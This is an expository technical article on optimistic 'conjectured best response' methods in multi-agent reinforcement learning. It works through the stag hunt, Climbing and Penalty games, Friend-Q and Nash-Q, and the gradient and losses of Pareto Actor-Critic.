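# Conjectured best responses in multi-agent reinforcement learning: maximising over other agents' joint actions and when this assumption holds

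## What must a learning agent assume about the other agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to increase its total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or a team of video game players, in the same environment.

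When several agents act at once, the reward for one agent's action depends on what the others do. To evaluate its own actions, an agent therefore needs an assumption about theirs, which may be implicit in the algorithm. One option is the optimistic conjecture that the others will choose whatever maximises the reward for the agent's own action. This conjecture is worth considering because the more obvious alternative, learning from how the others currently behave, can fail badly even when all the agents share a goal.

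### Games, returns and value functions

The standard model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). At each time step, all agents act at once, and their actions together form a joint action. Both the next state and each agent's reward depend on this joint action. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the usual model of single-agent learning, and one with two agents, one state and one round is a matrix game, a table of payoffs.

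An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A joint policy π contains one policy for each agent, and Gᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return when every agent follows π. The subscript −i means "every agent except i", so π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies and a₋ᵢ is their actions.

A Q-function estimates the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following some policy afterwards. For games, *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes independent learners, which estimate a value only for their own actions, from joint-action learners, which observe the other agents' actions and estimate a value for each joint action. Joint-action learners therefore learn a joint Q-function, Qᵢ(s,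 aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which holds more information but takes far more memory. For seven agents with six actions each, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives 42 values per state for independent learners and 6⁷ = 279,936 for joint-action learners.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The agent samples actions from the policy, then shifts the parameters to make each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Because returns are noisy, most methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of the actions chosen by the first, the actor. In the common "advantage" version, the actor's update depends on r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s and s′ is the next state. If this quantity is positive, the action turned out better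 than the critic's estimate, and its probability goes up.

Many multi-agent algorithms use these parts in centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm shares all agents' observations and actions, so a critic can take the joint action as an input. After training, each actor uses only its own observations and acts without the critic, so an agent can learn with a joint Q-function even if it cannot see its partners' choices when it acts.

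### What counts as a good outcome

A policy πᵢ is a best response to the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ if it maximises agent i's return Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) while π₋ᵢ stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could improve it for one agent without making another worse off.

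A Nash equilibrium can be worse for every agent than another possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to inform. In Murphy's version, both then serve three years, whereas they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

That is a conflict of interest, but agents can also end up in a bad equilibrium without one. In a no-conflict game, the same joint policies are best for every agent. Shared-reward games, in which all agents receive the same reward, are a special case. Murphy counts 78 structurally distinct games with two agents, two actions each and a strict ranking of the outcomes. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) reports that 21 of these are no-conflict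 games. In shared-reward games, every Pareto-optimal joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, as Matignon and colleagues point out, since no deviation could raise a payoff that is already the highest. The converse is false, because a game may have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and learners can get stuck in any of them.

### Why other learners make the environment move

Suppose the other agents have finished learning and their policies no longer change. Agent i can then treat them as part of the environment. From its point of view, the probability that action aᵢ in state s leads to state s′ is

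Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions and the product runs over the other agents j. This is the true transition probability, averaged over what the others might do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that the agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is exactly a best response to the others. Any sound single-agent algorithm will do.

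Tᵢ depends on the other agents' policies through the factor πⱼ. If those agents are also learning, their policies change between episodes, so Tᵢ and the agent's expected reward change too, even though the rules of the game stay the same. This change in an agent's effective environment, caused by other agents changing their policies, is called non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a moving target, because the best response changes whenever the others adapt. Most convergence guarantees for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply.

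In practice, stored experience also becomes outdated, because it came from a joint policy that no longer exists. An independent learner has trouble interpreting fresh experience too. Matignon and colleagues note that if an action that used to earn a high reward suddenly earns a low one, the learner cannot tell whether the cause is a partner's new policy, a partner's one-off experiment, or randomness in the game.

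A joint Q-function removes part of the difficulty. In a one-state game it is the payoff table, which does not change with the partners' behaviour. With many states it does change, because the value of a joint action includes future rewards, which depend on what everyone does later. Garrido-Merchán makes the same reservation about centralised critics, whose target is fixed only while the joint policy is fixed. Even with a perfect payoff table, an agent does not know which action its partner will choose.

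### Averaging in the stag hunt

The stag hunt is a small game in which the missing information decides the outcome. In the usual story, A means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and B means hunting a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. Christianos and colleagues use these payoffs, listed here by joint action:

| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
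| A | A | 4 | 4 |
| A | B | 0 | 3 |
| B | A | 3 | 0 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 |

Both agents like (A, A) best, so this is a no-conflict game. But (B, B) is also a Nash equilibrium, because if only one agent switches away from B, its payoff drops from 2 to 0.

At the start of training, policies are close to uniform. Against a partner that picks A half the time, A yields an expected return of 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 and B yields 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5. Both agents face these returns, so the policy gradient makes B more probable for each.

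More generally, let p be the probability that the partner plays A. Then A earns 4p and B earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2, so A is better only if p exceeds 2/3. The difference, 3p − 2, is also the slope that gradient ascent follows when it adjusts the agent's own probability of playing A. The slope is −0.5 at p = 0.5 and falls to −0.8 once the partner's probability has dropped to 0.4. As each agent plays A less often, the other has more reason to do the same, and both end at (B, B), where each earns 2 instead of the 4 available at (A, A).

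Both agents have calculated correctly, because B is the best response to a partner that chooses between its actions with equal probability. But the partner does this only because it has not learned anything yet. An agent that averages over this early behaviour adapts to a policy that will soon change, and its adaptation helps to determine what the partner learns.

More training does not necessarily repair the damage. Garrido-Merchán analyses the long-run behaviour of log-linear learning, a noisy learning rule, on a stag hunt with somewhat different payoffs. As the noise fades, the agents settle with probability 0.99995 on an equilibrium with a payoff of 3, although another has a payoff of 4. The dynamics of this learning rule determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so extra data or a larger network would not change the outcome.

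### The Climbing game and relative overgeneralisation

The failure also occurs in Claus and Boutilier's Climbing game, where both agents always receive the same payoff. In the stag hunt, a lone hare hunter receives more than the partner left waiting for the stag, but such differences cannot be the general explanation for the failure. The table gives the Climbing game's payoffs in the form Christianos and colleagues use, followed by the average and maximum of each row.

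| Agent 1's action | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Row average | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 | 7 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |

The best joint action is (A, A), which gives a reward of 11. But against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, and only C has a positive average. Agent 2's averages are similar, at −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, so both agents begin by favouring C.

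Claus and Boutilier followed a pair of learners that first settled on (C, C), worth 5. While agent 1 stayed with C, agent 2 discovered that B gave a reward of 6 and switched to it. Agent 1 then discovered that B gave 7 and switched too. They stayed at (B, B), because reaching (A, A) requires both agents to switch together, and an agent that tries A alone receives −30. Claus and Boutilier also proved that, if the learning rate and the exploration decrease in a suitable way, both independent and joint-action learners reach an equilibrium of a shared-reward repeated game, but the theorem does not specify which one.

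One might expect joint-action learners to do better, since they can learn that (A, A) pays 11. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments they did not do much better. The reason lies in how these learners used what they knew. They rated an action by

EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π Pr(aⱼ),

where Pr(aⱼ) is the frequency with which agent j had played aⱼ so far. That is an average over the partners' past behaviour, and it comes to roughly the same figure that an independent learner picks up from its rewards. Knowledge of the payoffs was therefore of little use while the assumption about the partner remained the same. If the agents had rated each action by its row or column maximum, both would have put A first.

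In this failure, called relative overgeneralisation, agents settle on a worse joint policy because its actions do better on average against partners who have not yet coordinated. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) credits the idea to 2004 work by Wiegand, which found that agents could end up in the worse equilibrium even when they explored very randomly. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal that will maul anyone who attacks alone. While each hunter sees the other acting at random, attacking looks like a bad idea, so neither learns to attack.

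Agents can miss the best joint action largely because of the gap between good and bad outcomes. Garrido-Merchán gives a shared-reward game with payoffs 10, −20, 0 in the first row, −20, 6, 0 in the second and 0, 0, 4 in the third. The row averages are −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the third action looks best to an agent that weights its partner's actions equally. The first action offers the highest payoff, but uncertainty about the partner hurts it most because its payoffs range over 30 points, compared with only 4 for the third. It is an equilibrium for both agents to choose the cautious third action, so they stay there and receive 4, whereas a central controller would choose the joint action worth 10 at once.

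An agent that averages over its partner's actions can undervalue the best action even without severe penalties. In one of Wei and Luke's examples, no payoff is below zero. The rows are 10, 0, 0, then 0, 5, 6, then 0, 6, 7, and their averages are 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so the action needed for the 10 ranks last. The same problem can occur when the partner sometimes plays the good action. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a three-action game that pays 3 if both agents choose A and −6 if only one does. A looks worse than the alternatives whenever the partner plays it with probability below 2/5, and a partner exploring uniformly over three actions plays it with probability 1/3.

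Wei and Luke hold that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, but they are writing about shared rewards, so their claim is compatible with the two-action stag hunt. Suppose that in a shared-reward game with two actions, (A, A) pays more than (B, B), but both agents prefer B when facing uniform partners. Agent 1's preference means that the B row has the larger sum, and agent 2's means that the B column does. Adding the two inequalities cancels the off-diagonal payoffs and implies that (B, B) pays more than (A, A), which is a contradiction. At most one of the two agents can therefore be misled in this way. In the stag hunt, the off-diagonal payoffs don't cancel, because the two agents receive different payoffs when they miscoordinate.

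Actor-critic methods can also suffer from relative overgeneralisation, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* as overfitting to the other agents' suboptimal behaviour. They find it in multi-agent policy-gradient methods that otherwise perform very well. This is to be expected from the stag hunt, where the gradient weights each action by how the partner currently plays.

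### The assumptions on offer

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of a predator that could expect its prey to minimise the predator's reward, play its part in a Nash equilibrium, or act as a teammate. Two other assumptions rest on observed behaviour, and the stag hunt shows that the five can lead to different actions. An agent can average over the others' current policies, as independent learners do, which leads it to B from a uniform start. It can also learn an explicit model of its partner and respond to the prediction, choosing A once the model puts the probability of A above 2/3. If it assumes the best case, in which its partner does whatever suits the agent most, A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, so it chooses A. In the worst case, which Wei and Luke associate with minimax-Q, an algorithm for zero-sum games, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2, so it chooses B. It can also assume that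 everyone will play an equilibrium, as the Nash-Q algorithm does, but (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, so it still needs a way to choose between them.

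## What exactly does the agent conjecture, and is it a best response?

The best-case assumption is that the others will do whatever suits the agent most. Christianos and colleagues make this precise. For a policy πᵢ of agent i, they define π⁺₋ᵢ as a policy of the other agents that maximises agent i's return:

π⁺₋ᵢ ∈ arg max Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where the maximum runs over π₋ᵢ.

This is the conjectured policy. ("Max" stands for the highest value, "arg max" for the choice that attains it.) An agent cannot search through every policy its partners might follow, so it approximates π⁺₋ᵢ with its joint Q-function, one time step at a time. For each of its own actions aᵢ in state s, it finds

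arg max Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where the maximum runs over a₋ᵢ,

and rates aᵢ by the value at that maximum. In the Climbing game, these ratings are the row maxima.

These formulas use only agent i's own returns, so the conjectured reply is the one that is best for agent i, whatever the others want. If all agents receive the same reward, a partner that knew aᵢ and cared only about its own return would choose the same reply.

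In the stag hunt, the conjecture can differ from agent 2's best response, even though this is a no-conflict game. If agent 1 hunts hare, it receives 3 when agent 2 waits for the stag and 2 when agent 2 also hunts hare. Agent 1 therefore conjectures that agent 2 will wait for the stag, although agent 2 would then receive 0 instead of the 2 it could get by hunting hare. The mistake is harmless here because agent 1 still rates hunting hare at 3 and hunting stag at 4. At (A, A), the joint action that both agents like best, the conjectured action is also in agent 2's own interest.

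### A best response to what?

An agent that acts on the conjecture often does not choose a best response to its actual partners. In a stag hunt with a partner that picks at random, for example, the best response is B, but the agent chooses A.

Christianos and colleagues write the agent's objective as maximising its return against π⁺₋ᵢ, so one could still call the choice a best response to the conjectured policy. But that policy depends on what the agent does. Suppose agent 1 plays C in the Climbing game. The most helpful reply is B, worth 6. If agent 1 holds that reply fixed, its best response is B, worth 7, and the most helpful reply to B is again B. The process stops at (B, B), where Claus and Boutilier's learners also got stuck.

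To find the 11 at (A, A), agent 1 has to work out a new conjecture for each of its actions before it compares them. Christianos and colleagues do this in their policy gradient, where the others' conjectured policy is conditional on agent i's action. The agent then maximises its own return over the whole joint action, including the parts it does not control. If the resulting joint policy is also the best one for everybody else, it is a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's part in it is a best response to the rest. When the agents' interests conflict, it may not be an equilibrium. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) point out in *Kant-Q* that in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's favourite joint action is to defect while the other cooperates.

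### From exploration rule to learning rule

An early version of the conjecture appears in the same 1998 paper that introduced joint-action learners. Claus and Boutilier had found that agents that averaged over their partners' past behaviour gained little from knowing the payoffs, and they looked for a way to use this knowledge. Their learners used Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where the temperature T falls over time so that the choice becomes less random. In "Optimistic Boltzmann" exploration, the value of an action is MaxQ(aᵢ), its highest Q-value over all combinations of the other agents' actions. The agent rates each action as though the others will "match" it.

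Claus and Boutilier also proposed two rules that are more cautious. "Weighted" optimism multiplies MaxQ by the estimated probability that the partner will match the action. The "Combined" rule takes a weighted average of MaxQ and the ordinary expected value, with equal weights in their experiment. In the stag hunt, an agent using the Combined rule with equal weights prefers A once its partner plays A with probability above 1/3, compared with 2/3 for an averaging agent. A purely optimistic agent prefers A whatever the partner has done so far.

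They tested the rules on the Penalty game, in which both agents receive the same payoff. The table shows the version with a penalty of −100 and one agent's actions relabelled.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 10 | 0 | −100 |

An agent facing a uniformly random partner averages −30 from A or C and 0.67 from B, so agents that choose by average payoff settle on (B, B), for a payoff of 2. In the experiment, which used a milder penalty of −10, ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes ended at 10 and sometimes at 2. Pure optimism did badly because two joint actions tie for best and neither agent considers which one the other is aiming for. The Weighted and Combined rules reached a payoff of 10 every time, and the Combined rule performed better during learning. Claus and Boutilier called these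 experiments preliminary, but they suggest that optimism works better when the agent also tracks what its partner does.

In that work, the agent used the maximum only to choose actions in a game with a single state. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) also includes the maximum in the values the agent learns. It does this in Friend-Q, the half of the algorithm meant for helpful partners, so the agent assumes their help in every future state as well as the present one.

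### Friend, foe and equilibrium values

Friend-Q and its main rivals share one update. After the agents take joint action a in state s, agent i receives reward rᵢ, the game moves to state s′, and agent i changes its estimate to

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)],

where α is the learning rate. The algorithms differ only in Vᵢ, the value they assign to the next state. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the alternatives side by side for two agents. The last column below applies them to the Penalty game.

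| Algorithm | Agent 2's assumed behaviour | V₁(s) | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | Maximises agent 1's return | max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) | 10 |
| Foe-Q | Minimises agent 1's return | max over P₁ of min over a₂ of Σ P₁(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) | 0 |
| Nash-Q | Plays its part in an equilibrium | Agent 1's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs Q₁ and Q₂ | 10 or 2, if the equilibrium is deterministic |
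| Belief-based learning | Continues as observed | max over a₁ of Σ Pr(a₂) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) | 0.67, if agent 2 has played uniformly |

Foe-Q uses the same value as minimax-Q, which Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) presented for two agents with exactly opposed goals. P₁ is a probability distribution over agent 1's actions, which the agent needs because a predictable choice may be easy to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general form of Littman's algorithm, which allows a group to contain both friends and foes. Agent i's friends work together to maximise its value, while its foes work together to minimise it.

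The choice of Vᵢ also affects decisions made before the agents have to coordinate. Suppose agent 1 can either take a reward of 3 and stop, or take nothing now and play the stag hunt at the next step, with γ = 0.9. Friend-Q values the hunt at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and enters it. Foe-Q values it at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and takes the reward of 3. Nash-Q could do either, depending on which equilibrium it uses. If agent 2 hunts hare, Friend-Q has given up a guaranteed 3 for a discounted reward of at most 1.8.

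Hu and Wellman presented their Nash-Q algorithm in full in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). To compute its target, the algorithm treats the current Q-values at s′ as the payoffs of a one-shot game and finds an equilibrium σ of that game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) writes the resulting value as Σ σ(a′) Q(s′, a′), an average over joint actions a′ weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. Unlike Friend-Q, Nash-Q takes account of the other agents' interests, but it requires agent i to estimate every agent's Q-function, while Friend-Q requires only agent i's own.

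*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Nash-Q learning can diverge if the agents base their updates on different equilibria. It gives two conditions, either of which guarantees convergence, given suitable learning rates and unlimited exploration. One is that every one-shot game encountered in learning has a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff. The other is that every such game has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which each agent would gain if some other agent deviated. In both cases, the agents must consistently use that equilibrium in their updates.

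Hu and Wellman's experiments with two grid games suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. Both games violated them, yet learning always converged in the first game, which had a single equilibrium Q-function, and only sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Shoham and colleagues object that the conditions must hold for all the intermediate estimates during learning, which is very unlikely and hard to check beforehand. They also object that agents facing several optimal equilibria would need an "oracle" to coordinate their choices.

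Friend-Q avoids part of this problem. A table of numbers has only one highest value, however many joint actions attain it, so the learning target is never ambiguous. The agents may still have trouble choosing their actions, as the pure optimists did in the Penalty game. When some joint action gives every agent its highest payoff, Friend-Q's value equals the agent's payoff in that equilibrium, so the agent gets the correct value without having to model the other agents' interests.

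### Conjectural equilibrium

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Communication and Computation Co-Optimization…* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "conjecture" for the optimistic maximisation, which it applies to companies that compete for shared network and computing resources while training models on users' devices. The word has another, older meaning in the literature on learning in games. In a conjectural equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs about how the others will respond, and what it then observes agrees with those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions that the agent never tries.

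Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, studied a simulated exchange economy in which one agent learned a model of how the others would respond. The system reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium, but the agent's initial belief strongly influenced which one. The agent's actions tended to make its expectations come true, and it sometimes ended up worse off than if it had never modelled the others.

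Similarly, at (B, B) in the stag hunt, an agent that expects its partner to play B can see B every time and have no reason to revise that expectation. An optimistic agent in the same situation rates A at 4, no matter how often its partner plays B. Poor early results therefore don't trap it as they trap averaging learners, but no amount of evidence about its partner will correct a wrong conjecture.

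### A partner that can see the move

In the definition of π⁺₋ᵢ, the others' policy suits agent i's policy as a whole, including any randomness in it. The approximation with the Q-function instead finds a separate reply for each action aᵢ, as if the others could see that action before choosing their own, even though all agents act at once.

The Penalty game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose agent 1 plays A and C with probability 1/2 each. A partner that sees agent 1's action replies to A with C and to C with A, and both agents earn 10 every time. A partner that knows only the probabilities must choose its reply in advance. If it chooses A or C, its average payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Its best option is B, which gives 0. Randomising would not help, since it only averages the payoffs from these three actions.

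In general, for a given state,

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) max Qᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ max Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) Qᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over aᵢ and the maxima over a₋ᵢ. On the left, the reply can vary with agent i's action, while on the right one reply has to serve for all of them. The two sides are equal if agent i always takes the same action. They are also equal if one reply is best for every action it might take, as in the stag hunt, where agent 1 always does better when agent 2 plays A.

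Foe-Q's formula puts the minimum outside the sum, as on the right-hand side, so the opponent knows agent 1's probabilities but not its action. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that chooses uniformly is therefore guaranteed an average of 0. It would always get −1 against an opponent that saw each move first. The order does not affect Friend-Q's value, because Friend-Q also maximises over agent 1's own action, which leaves no randomness to average over.

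The order does matter for methods that learn a stochastic policy, such as Christianos and colleagues' Pareto Actor-Critic. In the Penalty game, the action-by-action conjecture gives A and C a value of 10 each, so it also gives any mixture of the two a value of 10. But when agent 1 mixes only A and C, a partner that cannot see its action does better than 0 only if agent 1 plays one of them with probability above 10/11. Even at 95%, the best fixed reply earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The expected reward approaches 10 only as agent 1's policy becomes deterministic.

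Two agents could actually earn 10 while randomising if both saw the same coin toss and agreed to play (A, C) on heads and (C, A) on tails. This would be a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent receives a recommended action through a signal and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. Some algorithms use the value of such an equilibrium in place of the Nash equilibrium value used in Nash-Q. Shoham and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect agents to have the necessary signal when they play. The same objection applies to the action-by-action conjecture under decentralised execution, where each actor chooses its action using only its own observations.

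## How are the critic and the policy updated under the conjecture?

In Pareto Actor-Critic (Christianos et al.), each agent has an actor for its policy and a critic for its joint Q-function. The actor learns as if the other agents will respond to its current action in the most helpful way, and the critic assumes they will respond this way from the next time step onwards. But each agent collects experience with its real partners, so it has to learn about a joint policy that the agents aren't following.

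### The objective and its gradient

Agent i looks for a policy

πᵢ ∈ arg max Gᵢ(πᵢ, π⁺₋ᵢ),

where π⁺₋ᵢ is the conjectured policy of the others. Let π⁺ be the joint policy made up of πᵢ and π⁺₋ᵢ. Because the conjectured reply can depend on agent i's action, the probability of a joint action under π⁺ is

π⁺(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) = πᵢ(aᵢ | s) × π⁺₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ).

The usual policy gradient needs experience from the policy that the agent wants to improve, and no such experience exists for π⁺. Christianos and colleagues therefore use an off-policy gradient, which allows an agent to learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. They take it from Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, who developed it for a single agent. Degris and colleagues score a policy by

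J = Σ d(s) V(s),

where the sum runs over states, V(s) is the policy's expected return from s, and d(s) is the share of time that the data-producing policy spends in s. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, the product rule splits each state's gradient in two:

Σ [∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) + π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)],

where the sum runs over actions and ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The first part describes what happens if the agent picks a different action now. The second describes how a change of policy alters the rewards that come later, which is hard to estimate from another policy's data. Degris and colleagues leave it out.

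Now put π⁺ into the part that remains. Agent i can adjust only πᵢ, so ∇ applies to that factor alone. Tan and colleagues, who use the same gradient, write out this step and then replace ∇πᵢ with πᵢ∇log πᵢ, so that the agent can estimate the sum by sampling its own actions. If π⁺₋ᵢ puts all its probability on the best reply, the result is

Σ d(s) Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) max Qᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over states and agent i's actions, and the maximum over the others' actions. Qᵢ⁺ is agent i's expected return if the agents take the given joint action now and follow π⁺ afterwards. An ordinary multi-agent gradient has an average over the partners' actual actions where this one has the maximum.

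### What the dropped term costs

In a matrix game the dropped term is zero because nothing happens after the first joint action, but with many states it can matter. Degris and colleagues argued that their approximation keeps all the local maxima of J, but they later published an erratum that limits the result to tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state.

Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, show that the approximation amounts to giving states the wrong weights. The correct gradient has the same form, but d(s) gives way to

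m(s′) = d(s′) + γ Σ m(s) × Pr(s → s′),

where the sum runs over states s and Pr is the transition probability under the policy that the agent wants to improve. A state thus gains weight if that policy leads to it from other important states. Graves and colleagues prove that methods using d(s) can settle on the wrong policy in a three-state problem in which the policy cannot tell two of the states apart. If the policy can do the best thing in each state separately, the weights make no difference to where learning can stop, and this may be why the approximation often works well with large neural networks.

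Each actor sees only its own observations, so two states that differ in what a partner is doing may look the same to it, and a larger network would not necessarily help. In level-based foraging, a game that Christianos and colleagues use for testing, agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which need two agents. Suppose agent 1 is next to a two-agent item and cannot see whether its partner is there too. Trying to collect the item earns 1 if the partner is in place and −0.6 if it is not, and waiting earns 0. The penalty remains under the conjecture because even the most helpful partner cannot assist from the other side of the grid. If the partner is in place 10% of the time in real play, trying has a weighted value of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.44, and the actor learns to wait. If the corrected weights put half the total on the states where the partner is in place, the value is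 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the actor learns to try. The actor's update is therefore optimistic about partners' actions but not about how often they will be in a position to help.

### One gradient step in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the conjecture reverses the direction of the first update. Let each agent have a softmax policy, which keeps a number called a logit for each action and plays A with probability

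p = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)).

The derivative of p with respect to A's logit z_A is p(1 − p), so the gradient on that logit is p(1 − p) times the value of A minus the value of B. B's logit moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. At p = 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25. The table shows the first gradient and the resulting probabilities when both agents use the same method with a learning rate of 1.

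| Method | Value of A | Value of B | First gradient on A's logit | p after one step | p after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.125 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Conjectured gradient | 4 | 3 | 0.25 × (4 − 3) = +0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Under the conjecture, A's value stays 1 higher than the other action's, whatever the partner does. After two steps, the optimistic agents both play A with a probability above 2/3, and A is then also the better action against the partner's actual policy. From then on, the ordinary gradient would also lead them to (A, A).

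### The actor's loss

In practice the actor samples its own actions and reduces a loss, a number that measures how far it is from its aim:

−log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × [max Qᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − V⁺(s)].

Here oᵢ is agent i's own observation, and the baseline V⁺(s) is the average of the maxima for agent i's actions, weighted by its policy. An agent can compute this baseline from the joint Q-function, so, as Tan and colleagues point out, there is no need to train another network for state values.

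The baseline makes the updates less noisy. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt samples one action at p = 0.5. Without a baseline, the update changes A's logit by 0.5 × 4 = 2 if the agent draws A and by −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 if it draws B. The average is 0.25, the gradient in the table, but either update alone is far from it. Subtracting the baseline of 3.5 makes both updates 0.25.

Every action in the baseline's average needs its own conjectured reply. If the agent instead keeps the reply to the action it sampled, the baseline changes with that action and can distort the gradient. In the Penalty game, let agent 1 play A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Both actions have a conjectured value of 10, so the gradient should be zero. With the reply to the sampled action held fixed, the baseline is −34 for A and −56 for C, and the average update on A's logit is −5.28, which pushes the agent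 towards an even mixture. This error would not show up in the stag hunt, where the best reply to either action is A.

Degris and colleagues correct for off-policy data by multiplying each update by the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. For a partner in the stag hunt that picks at random, this ratio would be 1/0.5 = 2 whenever it played A, the conjectured reply, and 0 whenever it played B. The agent could therefore use only half its steps, or one in 32 with five such partners. The actor in Pareto Actor-Critic avoids the ratio by using the critic's value for the conjectured joint action, whatever the partners did at that step. But that value can be accurate only if the partners have played the joint action at some point, or if the network generalises from similar ones.

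### The critic's loss

For the critic, Christianos and colleagues use the squared difference between a target and the current estimate:

[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ⁺(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ′) − Qᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]².

The joint action in the last term is the one the agents actually took. In the target, agent i samples its next action aᵢ′ from its policy, and the maximum is over the other agents' next actions a₋ᵢ′. Friend-Q would maximise over both, but this critic evaluates the actor's current policy. The value of a state therefore reflects the return lost to agent i's own exploration but not to its partners' exploration.

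If the next state is the stag hunt and both policies are still uniform, the targets on average contain the following values before discounting.

| Critic | Agent i's next action | Partner's next action | Value of the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary centralised critic | Sampled | Sampled | 2.25 |
| Pareto Actor-Critic | Sampled | Maximised | 3.5 |
| Friend-Q | Maximised | Maximised | 4 |

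If agent 1 again chooses between a reward of 3 now and the stag hunt at the next step, the hunt is worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 under Pareto Actor-Critic, so entering it is better than taking the 3, though by a smaller margin than under Friend-Q. Under the ordinary critic, the hunt is worth 2.03, so taking the 3 is better. Once agent 1 always plays A, Pareto Actor-Critic and Friend-Q give the hunt the same value.

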